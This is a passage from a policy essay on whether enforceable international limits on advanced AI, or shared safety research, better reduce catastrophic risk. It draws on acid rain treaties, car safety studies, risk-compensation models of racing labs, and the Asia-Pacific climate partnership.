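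Testing the model is harder because evaluators can get different results by changing the wording of a question, and they can't foresee every way a model might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a model as safe. A worrying result doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either, since a model that answers difficult questions about biology may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. A company ordered to stop could dispute the order on any of these grounds.

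Other things escape inspection almost entirely. A better training algorithm doesn't have to pass through customs, and it lets developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. Developers can also improve a finished model by using more computing power after the initial training, and experts disagree about whether a limit should count that extra computing power. A thief who copies a model avoids the training limit altogether. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI companies cannot yet keep out a well-resourced government that is determined to steal from them.

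Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the largest AI training runs now, while these runs depend on large data centres. The limit would weaken as chips and algorithms improved, so it would give researchers more time to work on safety but would not solve the problem permanently.

Detection also has to lead to a penalty, and there are few detailed proposals for one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. They also discuss a plan by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states would deter each other without a treaty by threatening to sabotage any project close to superintelligence. The threat might slow a race for a while. But if companies became good at resisting cyberattacks, states might be able to threaten only missile strikes, and a state could attack a data centre by mistake. Sabotage would also do little to stop progress in algorithms.

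### Laws with penalties

A government can more easily enforce limits on companies in its own territory or market, because it can fine them without another state's consent. The EU has gone furthest with the most capable AI models. Its AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and order the company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

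The Commission's power to impose these fines began only in August 2026, so it is too early to know how the Commission will act when a major developer resists. But on paper, the limit is enforceable. Like the tanker rules, it applies to foreign companies, because anyone who wants to sell in the EU has to comply. It does not apply to a company that keeps its model out of the EU market, and the Act exempts AI for purely military use.

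New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is a much weaker limit. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These duties are enforceable, but they mostly concern disclosure, so a developer could meet them and still release a model that others considered dangerous. The fines are also small for a company that earns billions.

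### A conditional treaty

Domestic laws do little to ease the fear that a foreign rival will pull ahead. Scholefield and colleagues therefore propose a treaty that would allow AI development to continue unless tests found an unacceptable risk. Government safety institutes would set a compute threshold and evaluate every model above it during training, with access to the model's inner workings. Accredited auditors would examine each developer's security and management. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

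The condition makes the treaty easier to join than a ban, because a government that expects its models to pass gives up little by signing. Scholefield and colleagues also think trade and a share in the benefits of AI could attract members. Those incentives would work best on countries that lack advanced AI of their own, and less well on the United States and China, the two members the treaty most needs.

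The treaty is weakest on compliance. Each state would enforce it itself, so the American and Chinese governments would have to stop their own companies just when the companies' models looked most valuable. This is close to the self-inflicted penalty that Barrett criticized. The testing could have the same weakness, because a state may refuse to give foreign evaluators full access to its companies' models. Its own institute would then decide whether the risk was acceptable. Since the tests leave so much room for judgement, a government could avoid a pause without openly breaking the treaty.

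An international team of inspectors would help, and Scholefield and colleagues suggest one for data centres. The team would also need to see test results, and other members would need a penalty they were willing to use. One proposal in their review, by Trager and others, comes closer to meeting these requirements. An international body would certify that a country enforced common standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with those that had failed or refused certification. If the largest markets took part, staying out would be expensive. The plan still depends on the United States and China wanting to join, because together they could probably ignore everyone else.

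### What limits cost

A limit set too low can put harmless projects through expensive checks, while one set too high can miss dangerous projects. The proposals for international agreements that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed would start regulating at between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ operations. A US executive order under President Biden set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest of those proposals.

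The right threshold also changes as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over three years. Some researchers want officials to revise the threshold every few months. That would keep it accurate but also give companies regular opportunities to lobby for a looser one.

A strict limit may send the dangerous activity elsewhere. Barrett describes how industries that emit a lot of carbon shift to countries without emission limits. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* makes the same point about companies that sell made-to-order DNA. If only some countries require these companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, people seeking those sequences can turn to unregulated sellers. In AI, this shift could leave the world worse off than having no limit if careful developers slowed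 down and careless ones took their customers. Excluding unsafe models from large markets would reduce developers' incentive to move.

Delay also has a downside. If advanced AI would help cure diseases, delaying it will mean that people die whom it would have saved. How much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the extra time would reduce that chance. Experts disagree widely about both.

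Limits can also protect leading companies from competition. Audits that cost $20 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that earns $20 billion, but 40 per cent from one that earns $50 million. A compute threshold would exempt most small companies, but a challenger would face the full cost once it began to train models large enough to compete. The leading companies may support a limit partly for this reason. That does not make it a bad limit, and their support may even be necessary. Barrett notes that the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals were best placed to produce the replacements, and that the Montreal Protocol created a market for these while closing the market for the old chemicals.

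## The case that shared research prepares the way for limits

A treaty that pauses AI development when tests find an unacceptable risk is hard to write if governments disagree about which tests to use and what counts as unacceptable. People who see shared research as preparation for limits hope it can settle these questions first. Europe's treaties on acid rain are probably their best example.

### How Europe came to limit acid rain

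Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, which come largely from burning coal and oil, turn into acids in the air. In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén warned that Europe's sulphur emissions were acidifying rain and lakes, even far from their source. Sweden took the matter to the OECD, an organization of industrial countries, where most delegates thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), the Swedish delegate changed their minds only by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled between continents.

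Eleven countries then studied the problem together. They listed their emissions, sampled the air and rain, and used models to estimate how much of each country's pollution landed in each of the others. People called the resulting tables "blame matrices". In 1977 the project concluded that emissions from elsewhere in Europe measurably affected each country's air. A permanent monitoring network, EMEP, started that year. In 1979 governments signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, which made EMEP part of the treaty but set no emission limits.

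The first limit came in 1985, when members of a sulphur protocol promised to cut their emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993. A flat percentage cut doesn't target the places where pollution does the most damage, so in 1988 the convention's governing body decided to base the next negotiations on critical loads, the amounts of pollution that lakes or forests can take without significant harm. Countries mapped their own critical loads, and a research institute in Austria calculated the cheapest way to reduce the damage. Negotiators used these calculations to set the emission ceilings in a second sulphur protocol in 1994, and a 1999 protocol extended the method to several pollutants. Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by at least 80 per cent from their peak.

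### Did the monitoring cause the limits?

The order of events fits the middle position, but it doesn't prove that the monitoring led to the limits. UNECE (2019), the UN commission that hosts the convention, credits the treaty with building "mutual trust and learning" between scientists and policymakers, and Grennfelt and colleagues agree. Both sources are close to the events, since UNECE is describing its own treaty and Grennfelt helped develop the critical loads method.

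Public alarm may explain the 1985 protocol at least as well as shared research does. In 1980 the German scientist Bernhard Ulrich warned that sulphur was threatening Europe's forests, and newspapers printed many photographs of dying trees. Germany and some of its neighbours acted almost immediately, although researchers later struggled to show that acid rain was the only cause. Governments therefore adopted their first limit during a scare about forests, where the science was weaker than for lakes. The countries behind the protocol also already wanted a limit, since they had formed a group to push for a 30 per cent cut.

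The protocol was less effective than its results suggest, since some members met their target because factories closed. By 1993 its 21 members had together cut emissions by more than half, and every member had met the target, according to InforMEA, a UN website on environmental treaties. But Grennfelt and colleagues report that emissions in Eastern Europe didn't fall substantially until communist rule and much of the region's industry collapsed around 1990.

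There is better evidence that research shaped the later limits. Negotiators could not have set the 1994 ceilings as they did without maps of critical loads and models of where pollution travelled.

These protocols were legally binding but had no penalty for missing a target, so none was an enforceable limit. In 2001, 24 years after the OECD project reported its findings, an EU directive set national ceilings for member states. These were enforceable because the European Commission can take a government that breaks EU law to court.

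### What AI researchers have agreed

The International AI Safety Report is the closest AI equivalent to the OECD project. The British government led the work on an interim edition, published in May 2024, that summarized what scientists knew about the risks of advanced AI. Thirty countries contributed to it, including the United States and China. A full edition followed in 2025.

Researchers have also tried to agree on what to do next. In 2025, 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which produced the Venice statement on catastrophic risk, had brought leading Chinese and Western scientists together five times by early 2026. They agreed in Beijing in March 2024 on five red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself autonomously and helping to develop weapons. The Brookings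 Institution and Tsinghua University have also published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side.

China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, argues that joint research creates the shared knowledge governments will need to reach an agreement but cannot substitute for one. Private foundations pay for much of this research, which helped it continue after the US government turned against international AI governance in 2025.

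That independence from government makes it harder for the dialogues' work to reach policymakers. China Focus observes that the Americans who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress mostly work in separate professional circles. No one is responsible for passing the glossary's definitions to the US standards agency. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence but leaves foreign partners unsure whether the opinions they hear are independent. In Europe, by contrast, governments funded the acid rain monitoring under a dedicated protocol, and scientists regularly presented their results at the negotiations.

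The red lines are also much less precise than critical loads. Scientists can measure how many kilograms of sulphur fall on a hectare of forest, but they have no agreed unit for how close a model is to replicating itself. Two governments could endorse a red line on self-replication and still disagree about whether a particular model had crossed it.

### Which research rivals can safely share

Work on more precise tests could reveal something a government wants to keep from its rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) compares four areas of research, considering whether cooperation in each might make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets, or give a rival the chance to do harm.

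| Research area | More powerful AI everywhere | Rival catches up | Other secrets exposed | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

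Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Confirming the figure doesn't improve the model, but inspectors in a data centre might learn how its security works, and a rival that helped design the checks could hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance. Developing the method in public and paying outsiders to look for flaws would make such a flaw harder to hide.

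Protocols are written procedures that set out, for example, what a company's safety plan should contain or which accidents it should report. They carry little risk because they mostly record what all sides already know.

Shared research infrastructure includes software and computers. Someone could also use a computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster.

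To measure the upper limit of a model's abilities, testers look for ways to get its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can also involve sensitive weapons knowledge. To avoid leaking such information, a government could limit cooperation to less sensitive tests, such as how often a model makes false statements, but those tests are less relevant to catastrophic risks.

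These ratings are expert judgements, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare how much good each kind of research would do. The ratings still offer some support for the middle position, because an enforceable limit depends on verification, which is one of the safer areas in which to share research. Methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage, so rivals have plenty of useful work to do together. The US-China dialogue's plan to exchange testing practices could be riskier if it includes the tests themselves as well as general procedures.

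### Ten years of American research

Critics of the middle position worry that governments will use research as a reason to wait, as the United States did with acid rain in the 1980s. In June 1980 Congress authorized a ten-year research programme, later named the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP). Two months later, the United States and Canada agreed to negotiate a treaty on air pollution and set up joint groups of scientists to prepare it.

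Riordan, an American official who took part, writes in *Acid Deposition* that the groups agreed on how much each country emitted, what cuts would cost and how accurate the regional models were. They also agreed that sulphur had acidified a few hundred American lakes and about 100 Canadian ones. But the Americans refused to estimate the total number of acidified lakes from those already studied, because these might not be typical.

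The two sides also disagreed about a threshold. The Canadians wanted to recommend a maximum of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, because they had found no acidic lakes below that level. The Americans pointed out that some Scandinavian lakes could turn acidic at 10, and preferred to estimate the damage at a range of levels from 10 to 40 and let policymakers choose. Their approach was scientifically reasonable, but it gave the negotiators no single number to agree on, and the talks broke down in 1982.

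Domestic politics mattered at least as much. President Reagan and members of Congress from states with high-sulphur coal opposed large new cuts. Opponents said the cuts could cost $4 billion a year for up to 20 years, and they wanted more research first. NAPAP's annual research budget rose from $17.4 million in 1983 to $85.6 million in 1987, and Reason's *No Pap* (1990) puts the total at $500 million, an eighth of what opponents said the cuts would cost in a single year.

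Existing air pollution law stayed in force during the programme, but Congress passed no new law to cut sulphur dioxide until 1990. Much of the early research did not address what policymakers most wanted to know. In Janetos's *Lessons Learned From the Acid Deposition Research Experience*, a former manager of the research recalls that scientists spent nearly a decade on how acids form and move through the atmosphere. The public was more concerned about how many lakes were damaged and whether the damage would spread. The programme was also slow to report. Congress's auditors, the GAO, found in *Acid Rain* (1987) that managers had underestimated the time and staff needed to review the first assessment.

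In 1990 Congress finally limited sulphur dioxide from power plants and let companies trade emission allowances. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1999) credits NAPAP with revealing how widespread the effects of acid rain were. But the programme's findings had not made the case for action much more urgent. Reason reported that only 4 per cent of the lakes NAPAP sampled were acidic and that the programme found no evidence of harm to crops. Janetos asks whether the science mattered, answers "both yes and no", and says that most of the atmospheric research had little effect on the debate about the new law. Reagan's departure from office the year before may explain the timing better than the research does.

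This history doesn't prove that research caused the delay. Without NAPAP, opponents might have blocked a limit for just as long, and Congress would have known less when it acted. Riordan concludes that people demand more scientific certainty when they agree less about what to do. If so, more research on AI risk will not satisfy a government that opposes a limit for other reasons.

### Acting too early or too late

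Delay matters partly because a limit can become harder to adopt. Rabitz (2025) argues in *A theory of international technology regulation* that the obstacles change over time. When a technology is new, nobody knows much about its effects, and the few countries that have it oppose rules that others want, so governments tend to settle for vague, non-binding rules. Agreement becomes easier as knowledge improves and more countries acquire the technology. But by then, industries and laws have developed around it, making it expensive to change course.

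Weak early rules can add to this problem, because governments tend to turn them into law without rethinking them. Rabitz gives the example of nuclear power, where a 1994 convention made existing safety standards legally binding, but its requirements for reporting and review remained weak despite the Chernobyl disaster of 1986.

The theory rests on two case studies and on judgements about what governments would otherwise have done. Acid rain is a partial exception, since governments limited emissions from coal power even though it was entrenched. For AI, the theory gives a reason to act early and to make early rules easy to revise.

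Invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent a year without a limit. A crude limit available today would cut it to 0.6 per cent, and a better one that needs more research would cut it to 0.2 per cent. Adding up the annual chances gives a rough total for 20 years.

| Policy | Chance of catastrophe over 20 years |
|---|---|
| Crude limit now, better limit after 5 years | 6% |
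| No limit for 5 years, then the better one | 8% |
| Crude limit now, never improved | 12% |
| No limit for 10 years, then the better one | 12% |
| No limit for 5 years, then only the crude one | 14% |

Starting with a crude limit is best if governments can improve it later. If they can't, waiting five years for the better limit is safer, provided they then adopt it, but a ten-year wait has no such advantage. If opposition hardens during the wait and governments can agree only on the crude limit, they would have done better to adopt it at the start.

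### Telling preparation from delay

Supporters of acid rain controls in Congress saw the danger of endless research. Riordan lists three conditions they set for accepting research instead of action: opponents had to show why a gap in knowledge mattered to policy, scientists needed a reasonable prospect of narrowing it within five to ten years, and the government had to pay for the work. These conditions led to more useful research, including a national survey of lakes that began in 1984, but did not commit anyone to act on the results. Congress had not decided in advance how many acidic lakes would justify a limit, so both sides could claim that the survey supported them.

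Europe's governments did more to settle this in advance. In 1988 they agreed to base the next limits on critical loads, then asked every member to map its own. A government that disliked its result could still dispute the limit, but it had already accepted the method for setting it.

Rivals that pool AI research could likewise agree beforehand on which test to use, what result would trigger a pause and when they would decide. They would also need to agree on what happens if the research is inconclusive. If no limit applies until the science is settled, a developer that opposes limits benefits from leaving questions unanswered. If a provisional limit takes effect on a fixed date unless research shows it is unnecessary, the same developer has a reason to help finish the research. The provisional limit would also need a review date, so that a poor first version did not become permanent.

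Fixing a threshold early is risky because the science may change. The dispute over 20 kilograms of sulphate shows how hard it can be to defend a single number. A deadline is also easy to postpone. A government that agreed to decide on a limit by 2028 could ask for two more years of study, and unless it faced some consequence for the delay, its rivals could do little except complain.

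## Whether developers use safety advances to lower risk or to move faster

Research can replace a limit, or fill the time until governments agree on one, only if it makes the technology safer in practice. A better safety method doesn't guarantee that. A company that learns to control its models more reliably can release the same kind of model at a lower risk, or a more powerful one at the old risk. The second choice is a form of risk compensation, in which the company uses the safety advance to move faster.

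### Safer cars

American states began to require seat belts in new cars in the 1960s, and federal safety standards followed. These rules would have reduced deaths if people had kept driving as before, but the economist Sam Peltzman suspected that drivers had become less careful because they were more likely to survive a crash. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) reported evidence that drivers had taken somewhat more risks since the rules came in. A critic, Robertson (1977), wrote in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* that Peltzman had concluded that extra deaths outside the car offset the lives saved inside it.

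Later researchers mostly found a smaller effect, usually with riskier driving offsetting only part of the equipment's protection. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the equipment's protection seemed to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's model on better data and found little or no offset. The exact size of the effect remains uncertain because many of these studies compare total deaths across states or countries, where much else also changes.

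If Peltzman was right about who died, safer cars benefited drivers but led to more deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. An AI company is in a similar position to those drivers, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm are neither its owners nor its customers.

Riskier behavior seems to offset more of the benefit of safety measures in motor racing than in ordinary driving. *Notes on risk compensation*, an essay that uses AI as its running example, describes the evidence from NASCAR, the American stock car series, as especially strong. An ordinary driver gains little by speeding, while a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win. States that compete militarily may behave more like racing drivers, which is why some people fear that help with nuclear safety encourages them to adopt riskier military postures.

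### Why competition can use up the whole gain

In 2022 Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues developed the safety-performance tradeoff model, which applies this idea to AI. In the model, a company that wants a more capable AI system has to accept a higher chance of disaster. A safety advance makes every level of performance safer, but all the companies learn of it, and each can push performance further to beat the others. This can cancel the entire safety gain, leaving the systems they deploy as risky as before. Risk can even rise, though Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version of the model, thinks the assumptions behind that result are very unlikely to hold in practice.

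The exception is a company that has already pushed performance as far as it can afford. It can't respond to a safety advance by speeding up, so any advance lowers the risk. Such a company probably cares little about safety, since a careful one would have stopped earlier. Small safety advances may therefore help most with careless companies, while only large ones are sure to reduce the risk from fairly careful companies.

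An invented example, much simpler than the published model, shows how the gain can disappear. Two firms each choose a level of performance. A firm with performance *p* whose rival has performance *q* wins with probability *p*/(*p* + *q*), so a firm with twice its rival's performance has a two in three chance of winning. If it wins, it causes a disaster with probability *p*/*k*, where *k* measures how safe the technology is. The firm gets 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 otherwise, so its expected payoff is *p*/(*p* + *q*) × (1 − *p*/*k*).

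When the firms are level, a firm that raises its performance by 1 per cent raises its chance of winning by about half a per cent and lowers the chance of avoiding disaster by *p*/(*k* − *p*) per cent. The two effects are equal when *p* = *k*/3. At that point neither firm wants to change its choice, and the risk of disaster, *p*/*k*, is one third, however safe the technology is.

| | Safety, *k* | Performance, *p* | Risk of disaster | Payoff to each firm |
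|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 |
| After the advance | 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.33 |
| After the advance, with performance capped at 1 | 6 | 1 | 17% | 0.42 |

The firms gain nothing from the safety advance unless something caps their performance, so without a cap they have no reason to fund it together. The cap could be a natural limit, like the one in the published model, or an enforceable limit. With an enforceable limit, the research would lower risk because the limit was in place. Both firms would welcome that limit, since each would still win half the time and the prize would be more likely to survive.

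The full offset depends on three assumptions. First, the risk depends only on the ratio of performance to safety, so a technology that is twice as safe allows twice the performance at the same risk. Second, the chance of winning depends only on how the firms compare, so neither gets ahead if both double their performance. Third, performance costs nothing and has no upper limit. If each unit of performance instead costs a quarter of the prize, doubling *k* from 3 to 6 cuts the risk from one sixth to one ninth. The risk would have fallen to one twelfth if the firms had not responded, so their response cancels a third of the potential reduction.

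AI developers probably have little room to move faster in some ways and plenty in others. In a given month, a company can't train a larger model than its chips allow, but it can release a finished model sooner or let it act with less supervision. The limit on training also rises as chips and algorithms improve.

A developer can fully offset a safety advance even without a rival. *Notes on risk compensation* describes a single developer whose benefit grows without limit as its AI becomes more capable. If the developer thinks life without AI would be as bad as a catastrophe, it offsets the safety advance exactly. In the likelier case that it prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, safety advances make a catastrophe more probable, because without them the developer would not deploy a very dangerous system at all. The essay compares this to early flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often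 as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and fewer planes would crash. Later safety work made each flight much safer, since airlines have little to gain from flying recklessly.

### Hostile rivals and shared information

How much risk rivals accept also depends on how hostile they are and how far apart they are in capability. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between a leading state and a laggard. If the two are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard avoids the risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the gap is small, the laggard cuts corners on safety to gamble for an advantage, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. Research that leaks useful knowledge to a rival could therefore lower the risk between very hostile states and raise it between less hostile ones.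 Stafford and colleagues also find that when states are holding back from the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer may reduce risk less than intended or even increase it.

Rivals that share test results may also reveal how capable their systems are. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to adopt a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster for all of them. In the model, states compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they learn that they are close. On balance, the race is less risky when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead makes victory much more likely.

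More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In the two-firm example, if a firm with twice its rival's performance had odds of winning of four to one instead of two to one, each firm would choose *p* = *k*/2 and the risk would rise from a third to a half. People who expect advanced AI to give its first owner lasting military dominance believe the race is highly decisive, so they have more reason to worry about exchanging test results than people who expect rivals to catch up within months.

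Another proposal is to subsidize careful developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which presents a related model of racing developers, finds that these subsidies don't reliably improve safety if the recipients are only slightly more careful than their competitors.

### A race between three AI companies

In two papers, the economist Li Gan estimates how much difference a race makes, using a scenario instead of data. The scenario covers the period in which AI progresses from automating the engineering of AI models to surpassing human scientists in every field. A lab puts 50 per cent of its computing power into making models more capable, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. With this split, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Both figures are judgments by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and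 Gan also tries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Safety knowledge accumulates, and a year of safety research at the 5 per cent share cuts the danger at every later stage by nearly two thirds.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one lab under a regulator who moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on. If customers give up 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the period, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent in the milder case. Because the lab can't put more into capability research and the model includes no rival that reacts, all the extra safety research goes into lowering the risk.

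In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) lets three labs race. Each chooses how much computing power to put into capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up:

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if labs keep their old pace | Risk after labs speed up | Share of the gain lost |
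|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 75% | 75% | – |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice | 32% | 44% | 29% |

The labs speed up because, with better safety research, an extra month of delay removes less danger. Speeding up offsets only part of the safety gain, as most studies of cars also found. One reason may be that the labs have limited room to go faster. Even if each put 95 per cent of its computing power into capability research, the most the model allows, the period would shrink only from 18 months to 14.6.

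A bigger problem in this model is the risk that labs accept in the first place. Arriving a month earlier gains a lab about 2.75 per cent of what it expects to earn, almost all from better odds of winning the prize. The lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the other two labs bear the rest. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if that removes three times as much danger as the 2.75 per cent it gives up, or about 8.3 percentage points of risk summed over the months. If the three labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25 points, since one of them will win the prize whatever pace they choose.

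The pace that is best for the labs as a group stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6 per cent. But it leaves only 0.06 per cent of computing power for capability research, and it is hard to imagine any government imposing that limit. A rule that delays all the labs by at most 12 months reduces the risk to 47 per cent. If the labs race but each puts 25 per cent of its computing power into safety, the risk is 54 per cent. Safety research on that scale lowers the risk almost as much as a year's delay, though someone would probably have to enforce it too. If only one lab slows to the pace that is best for the group, the others slow partly and the risk is 57 per cent. The White House accord sets no limit on speed, so it would not slow the race in this model.

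In the model, sharing capability research slows it, because if every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead and each chooses the pace that is best for the group. In practice, labs publish later and less completely, and foreign rivals can use what they publish. Publishing could also help people who want to misuse AI, which the model leaves out.

Gan set the strength of competition so that racing labs would choose to put 50 per cent of their computing power into capability research, so the model is not evidence that real competition is that strong. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, the amount by which a month's delay must reduce that risk falls from 8.3 percentage points to 1.7. The model's labs also set their pace once and keep to it, whereas real companies watch each other and adjust. The direction of the response depends on the starting point. If safety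 research becomes a quarter less productive, the labs also speed up, because they now learn less by waiting.

### What people did in a laboratory race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, observed people making this kind of choice. They recruited 338 participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one in five chance of ending after each further round. The player who went furthest won a prize.

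A winner who had played unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds played unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. In the 90 per cent group, someone who played unsafe in half the rounds and won had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers had predicted that people would play safer at a maximum of 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but found no difference. This is mildly encouraging about risk compensation, because people who faced the lower maximum did not take more chances, so their risk of a setback fell by about a third. The researchers later added a group with a maximum of only 10 per cent. Participants in that group seem to have played unsafe more often, but the difference was not statistically significant after the first round. A separate test of participants' attitudes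 to risk did not predict their choices.

However, a full offset was barely possible in this experiment because a built-in performance limit kept players to at most 1.5 steps a round. They also risked only their own earnings, while an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

Participants responded more clearly to their rivals. If the two were level and a participant had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival was associated with about 1.8 times the odds of playing unsafe next. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. When both had just played safe, each step a participant was ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of playing unsafe, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for first-round choices. For a participant who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds rose slightly with each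 step ahead.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much safer people would have played without one. If the response to rivals is real, that is a reason to prefer arrangements that let developers see each other acting safely. Shared testing could provide some of that reassurance without a penalty.

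There is little direct evidence from AI companies. *Notes on risk compensation* suggests that training on human feedback, by making models more reliable, may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable ones. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the labs would have released without that training. Gan notes that Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had delayed some releases so that safety measures could keep pace. Company decisions may also depend on factors that models of risk compensation ignore. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that the usefulness lost to a safety measure is an important predictor of whether the measure is politically feasible, but perhaps not the largest one.

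### Safety research that makes models more capable

Risk compensation requires a developer to choose to go faster. Some safety research speeds up development without that choice, because it directly makes models more capable.

Common tests make it hard to tell progress in safety from progress in capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and found that many safety tests ranked the models in a similar order. MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-part questions that researchers have used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7 per cent with the capability score, higher than the average correlation of 67.5 per cent among the capability tests themselves. A company could therefore raise its MT-Bench score by training a larger model and present the result as progress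 on safety.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and results may differ for newer models and tests. Improvements that come from greater capability can also be useful, since more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. But those systems can do more harm if misused, so a rising score on such a test is weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

Companies find it difficult to separate safety work from other research in their own accounts. In 2026 Anthropic estimated that about 6 per cent of its research computing power went to safety, but Gan points out that the estimate relied on best-effort labels for a single week.

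Whether safety research also advances capability matters for any rule that reserves computing power for safety. Gan had the regulator set a rule before knowing how safety research would work, then compared it with the best choice under each of 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety research did not advance capability, the fixed rule raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.28 percentage points. In the other three, it raised the chance by up to 5.9 points in the main case. Safety research that also advanced capability delayed progress less and cost customers less, so a regulator who knew this could have required more of it. Learning in advance whether safety research was unusually unproductive would not have reduced the 5.9-point increase.

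## What happened in climate and ozone policy

Climate and ozone policy provides almost forty years of real outcomes, whereas a model of a race depends on the costs and payoffs its builder chooses. Over those years, governments have pooled research without setting limits, accepted limits with hardly any penalty for breaking them, and combined research with a limit they were prepared to enforce.

### The Asia-Pacific Partnership

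The clearest attempt to replace limits with pooled research was the Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate. Australia, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United States launched it in Sydney in January 2006, and Canada joined the next year. The six founders produced nearly half the world's greenhouse gases. The American and Australian governments, which had refused to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, presented the Partnership as a better approach. According to Yu (2019), in *Climate Clubs and Global Decarbonization*, the Partnership had no emission targets, timetables or compliance mechanism.

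Officials and companies worked together in eight task forces, which a US government fact sheet, *Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate* (2006), lists as aluminium, buildings and appliances, cement, cleaner fossil energy, coal mining, power generation, renewable energy, and steel. Japanese cement experts visited factories in China and India and advised them on saving energy. A cement training project attracted more than 1,500 researchers and engineers, but nobody checked how much their factories had improved. Only 5 per cent of the first projects involved researching, demonstrating or deploying technology. Most of the others collected and passed on information.

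The seven governments committed about $200 million, of which the United States provided $65 million. By 2009 they had approved 175 projects, an average of little more than $1 million each. A single large carbon capture plant can cost about $1 billion.

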